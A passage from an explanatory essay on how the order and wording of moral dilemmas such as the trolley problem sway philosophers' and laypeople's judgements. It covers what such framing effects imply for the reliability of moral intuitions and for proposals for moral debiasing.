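A fifth of the philosophers claimed expertise on the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, and two fifths said they already had a stable opinion about them. The order of the cases affected these philosophers at least as much as it affected the rest. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two trolley cases equally when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. The shift was larger than among other philosophers, but that difference may be due to chance.

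The results fit earlier research on framing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger, who found no significant difference between types of participant in how strongly wording affected them.

These results count heavily against the idea that a philosophy degree makes snap judgements more stable. They are weaker evidence about slow reflection. Fifteen seconds is very little time compared with the years some philosophers spend on these cases, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman wouldn't expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote a classic paper on the trolley problem, to change her view depending on the order of the cases. But they found no level of expertise at which the effect disappeared.

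### From changed answers to error rates

The Mazda study shows how much we can learn about accuracy from such results. Suppose half of people hear about the stranger first and half hear about the friend first, and the order doesn't affect whether it is worse to lie to a friend. If it is worse, 88 per cent of the first half and 66 per cent of the second half are right, for an average of 77 per cent. If it isn't, 12 per cent and 34 per cent are right, for an average of 23 per cent. The experiment therefore narrows people's average accuracy to either 77 or 23 per cent, but we can't tell which is correct without knowing whether it is worse to lie to a friend.

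The order determined at least 22 per cent of the answers, since 88 − 66 = 22, but the share could be higher. Perhaps 34 per cent of people would say yes if they began with the stranger and no if they began with the friend, while 12 per cent would do the opposite. The totals would still be 88 and 66, but the order would have determined 46 per cent of the answers. Each participant saw only one order, so we can't tell how many changes cancelled out.

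### Whether the effects are large enough to matter

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. Demaree-Cotton replied that this depends on the size of the effects, which he never calculated. She collected the published results and subtracted each percentage-point difference between framings from 100 to estimate what percentage of people would have given the same answer under either framing. For the statistically significant effects, the estimates ranged from 60 to 96 per cent and averaged 80.

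Sinnott-Armstrong suggested that a belief isn't justified if its chance of being wrong is as high as 45 per cent. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80 per cent reliability easily meets this standard and is probably enough to give a belief some initial justification.

The 80 per cent figure measures how many people's answers stay the same, but Sinnott-Armstrong's limit is on how many answers are wrong. If 20 per cent of people would change their answer, and the two versions are equally common, framing alone makes only about 10 per cent of answers wrong, which helps her case. But the other 80 per cent could all be wrong too. Her argument shows that framing effects of this size don't discredit intuitions by themselves, so people who trusted their intuitions for other reasons can still trust them.

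Her average also depends on which studies she includes. She leaves out questions about which option people would choose, because choosing an option may differ from judging it morally. That excludes Tversky and Kahneman's original disease problem, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman think the problem does call for a moral judgement, since lives are at stake. By her method, only 53 per cent of the philosophers in the 2015 study would have made the same choice under both wordings. If the risky programme is the right choice, they were right (32 + 79)/2 = 55.5 per cent of the time, and if the safe one is, 44.5 per cent. Either way they did about as well as someone flipping a coin. (If the programmes are equally good, as the equal expected number of survivors might suggest, neither choice is an error. The effect of the wording would still be odd.)

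Several irrelevant influences may also act at once. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention a study in which the clean smell of Lysol affected philosophers' moral judgements. If three independent influences each left 80 per cent of judgements unchanged, only 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would be unaffected by all three. Demaree-Cotton raises this worry herself and answers that nobody had studied how such influences combine.

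Her argument that the results don't extend to moral intuitions in general is stronger. Experimenters choose dilemmas because people find them hard, and research outside ethics suggests that framing matters less when people have strong opinions. It is difficult to imagine a change of wording that would make people approve of torturing a child. Leila's intuition about the hospital that neglects patients born on a Tuesday is probably just as stable. But philosophers also rely on intuitions about much less familiar cases, such as the enormous populations in the Repugnant Conclusion, and those intuitions seem less likely to be stable.

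### Learning from an earlier case

A judgement can change with order for a good reason. Clara's forecast after five flips of a coin reasonably depends on which five she has seen. Someone who reads Push first may likewise learn from it, for example, that they object to killing one person to save others, and apply this to Switch.

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish this kind of updating from an order effect that remains after people have seen everything. Updating is common and often reasonable, so it doesn't show that a judgement is unreliable. They think the evidence for lasting order effects is weak, and add that if order effects discredited moral intuitions, they would also discredit perception, memory, testimony and careful reasoning, which depend on order in the same way.

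The trolley ratings are open to this objection because participants rated each case before they had seen the next. But philosophers who already know both cases presumably have little to learn from reading one of them again. They also gave their opinion of the doctrine of double effect after reading all the cases, when everybody had the same information. If the order still influenced the philosophers' answers, learning can't easily explain why.

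The order of the cases seemed to influence whether philosophers accepted the doctrine in 2012, but the effect did not appear in 2015, when 59 per cent accepted it after reading Switch first and 62 per cent after reading the other case first. The 2015 study also included different cases, and too few philosophers were in conditions close to the original for a proper comparison. Schwitzgebel and Cushman call their findings about principles equivocal, so the best reply to Horne and Livengood rests on the least secure evidence.

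The effect of wording is harder to explain as learning, because it was large in the first disaster question people answered. Preferring the safe programme in one version and the risky one in the other would be reasonable if people took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600. But the wording should then have had the same effect on the second question, and instead people's second answers moved towards their first.

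The comparison with perception is partly fair. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has just been in hot water, yet people still trust their sense of touch. But they can check the water's temperature with a thermometer, and there is no such check for moral intuitions, as Cummins complained.

### Errors that don't depend on order or wording

Tests that vary the order and wording of moral cases can detect a flaw only if it makes people's answers vary. The Tuesday agent would always give no weight to people born on a Tuesday, so its answers to a hundred cases would be the same in every order and wording, and it would look far more reliable than the philosophers. A survey of slaveholders might likewise have found that nearly all of them denied slaves equal rights, however the question was put.

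Stability therefore isn't a good guide to which of two conflicting intuitions to keep. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that order affects people's judgement of an act only if they normally accept the act and have just read about one they reject. Judgements of Push shifted slightly in 2015, which suggests that this is a tendency and not a strict rule, but Switch does seem to be less stable. Yet Peter Singer keeps the judgement about Switch and rejects the one about Push, because he discounts the aversion to pushing as a product of evolution. He could be right, since an evolved aversion might be both very stable and mistaken.

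The experiments also depend on agreement about which details are morally irrelevant. In one study that Demaree-Cotton discusses, participants judged whether someone was morally obliged to shoot one person to save others. Among people without philosophical training, 19 per cent thought so if the story was about "you" and 53 per cent if it was about a man called Jim. Among philosophers, the share fell from 36 per cent for "you" to 9 per cent for Jim. Sinnott-Armstrong counts this as a framing effect. Demaree-Cotton isn't convinced, because people know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's. Her explanation may be right, but it doesn't obviously explain why the two groups shifted in opposite directions.

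If a whole society shared the Tuesday bug, its psychologists could run an experiment that varied only the patients' birthdays. They would find an enormous effect, but would take it as a sign that people were paying attention to something important, as we do when people's judgements depend on how many will die.

### Moral debiasing

Psychologists have had some success in correcting errors of judgement outside ethics. Doctors, for example, often overestimate the chance that a patient with a positive test has the disease. They do better if they learn to turn percentages into counts, for example by restating "9.6 per cent of women without breast cancer test positive" as "96 out of every 1,000". *Towards Enhancing Moral Agency through Subjective Moral Debiasing* proposes to develop similar techniques for moral reasoning. Researchers can check the doctors' estimates by calculating the correct probability,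 but moral debiasing needs its own definition of an error.

The proposal defines a moral error as an act that conflicts with the person's own morality, whether or not that morality is true. For example, Rachael believes in racial equality, but an unconscious bias leads her to hire a white applicant over a black applicant she would have chosen if she hadn't known the applicants' races. She has made a mistake by her own standard, and a technique that removed the bias would help her act as she already thinks she should.

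Debiasing in this sense does more than make someone consistent. Justine thinks that murderers deserve to die, and sentences Iona to death in the false belief that she is a murderer. The sentence fits everything Justine believes, but it still counts as an error because an idealised version of her, who knows the relevant facts, wouldn't want it. That version also has any other traits that Justine, under ordinary good conditions, regards as authoritative, such as compassion or respect for tradition. If she thinks people judge best when they are compassionate, debiasing could correct harsh opinions that she has held consistently all her life. But like other kinds of idealised reflection, it can't correct a flaw that also affects which traits she regards as authoritative.

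Removing an inconsistency may not bring someone closer to the truth. When a reader suggested telling philosophers about order effects and letting them reconsider, Schwitzgebel replied that this might reduce the effect, or might increase it by making them more anxious to be consistent. He added that their answers could become stable without tracking the moral truth. A philosopher who learned that the order had influenced her could decide that Switch and Push were both wrong, that both were permissible, or that only Switch was permissible, and then give the same answer for the rest of her career.
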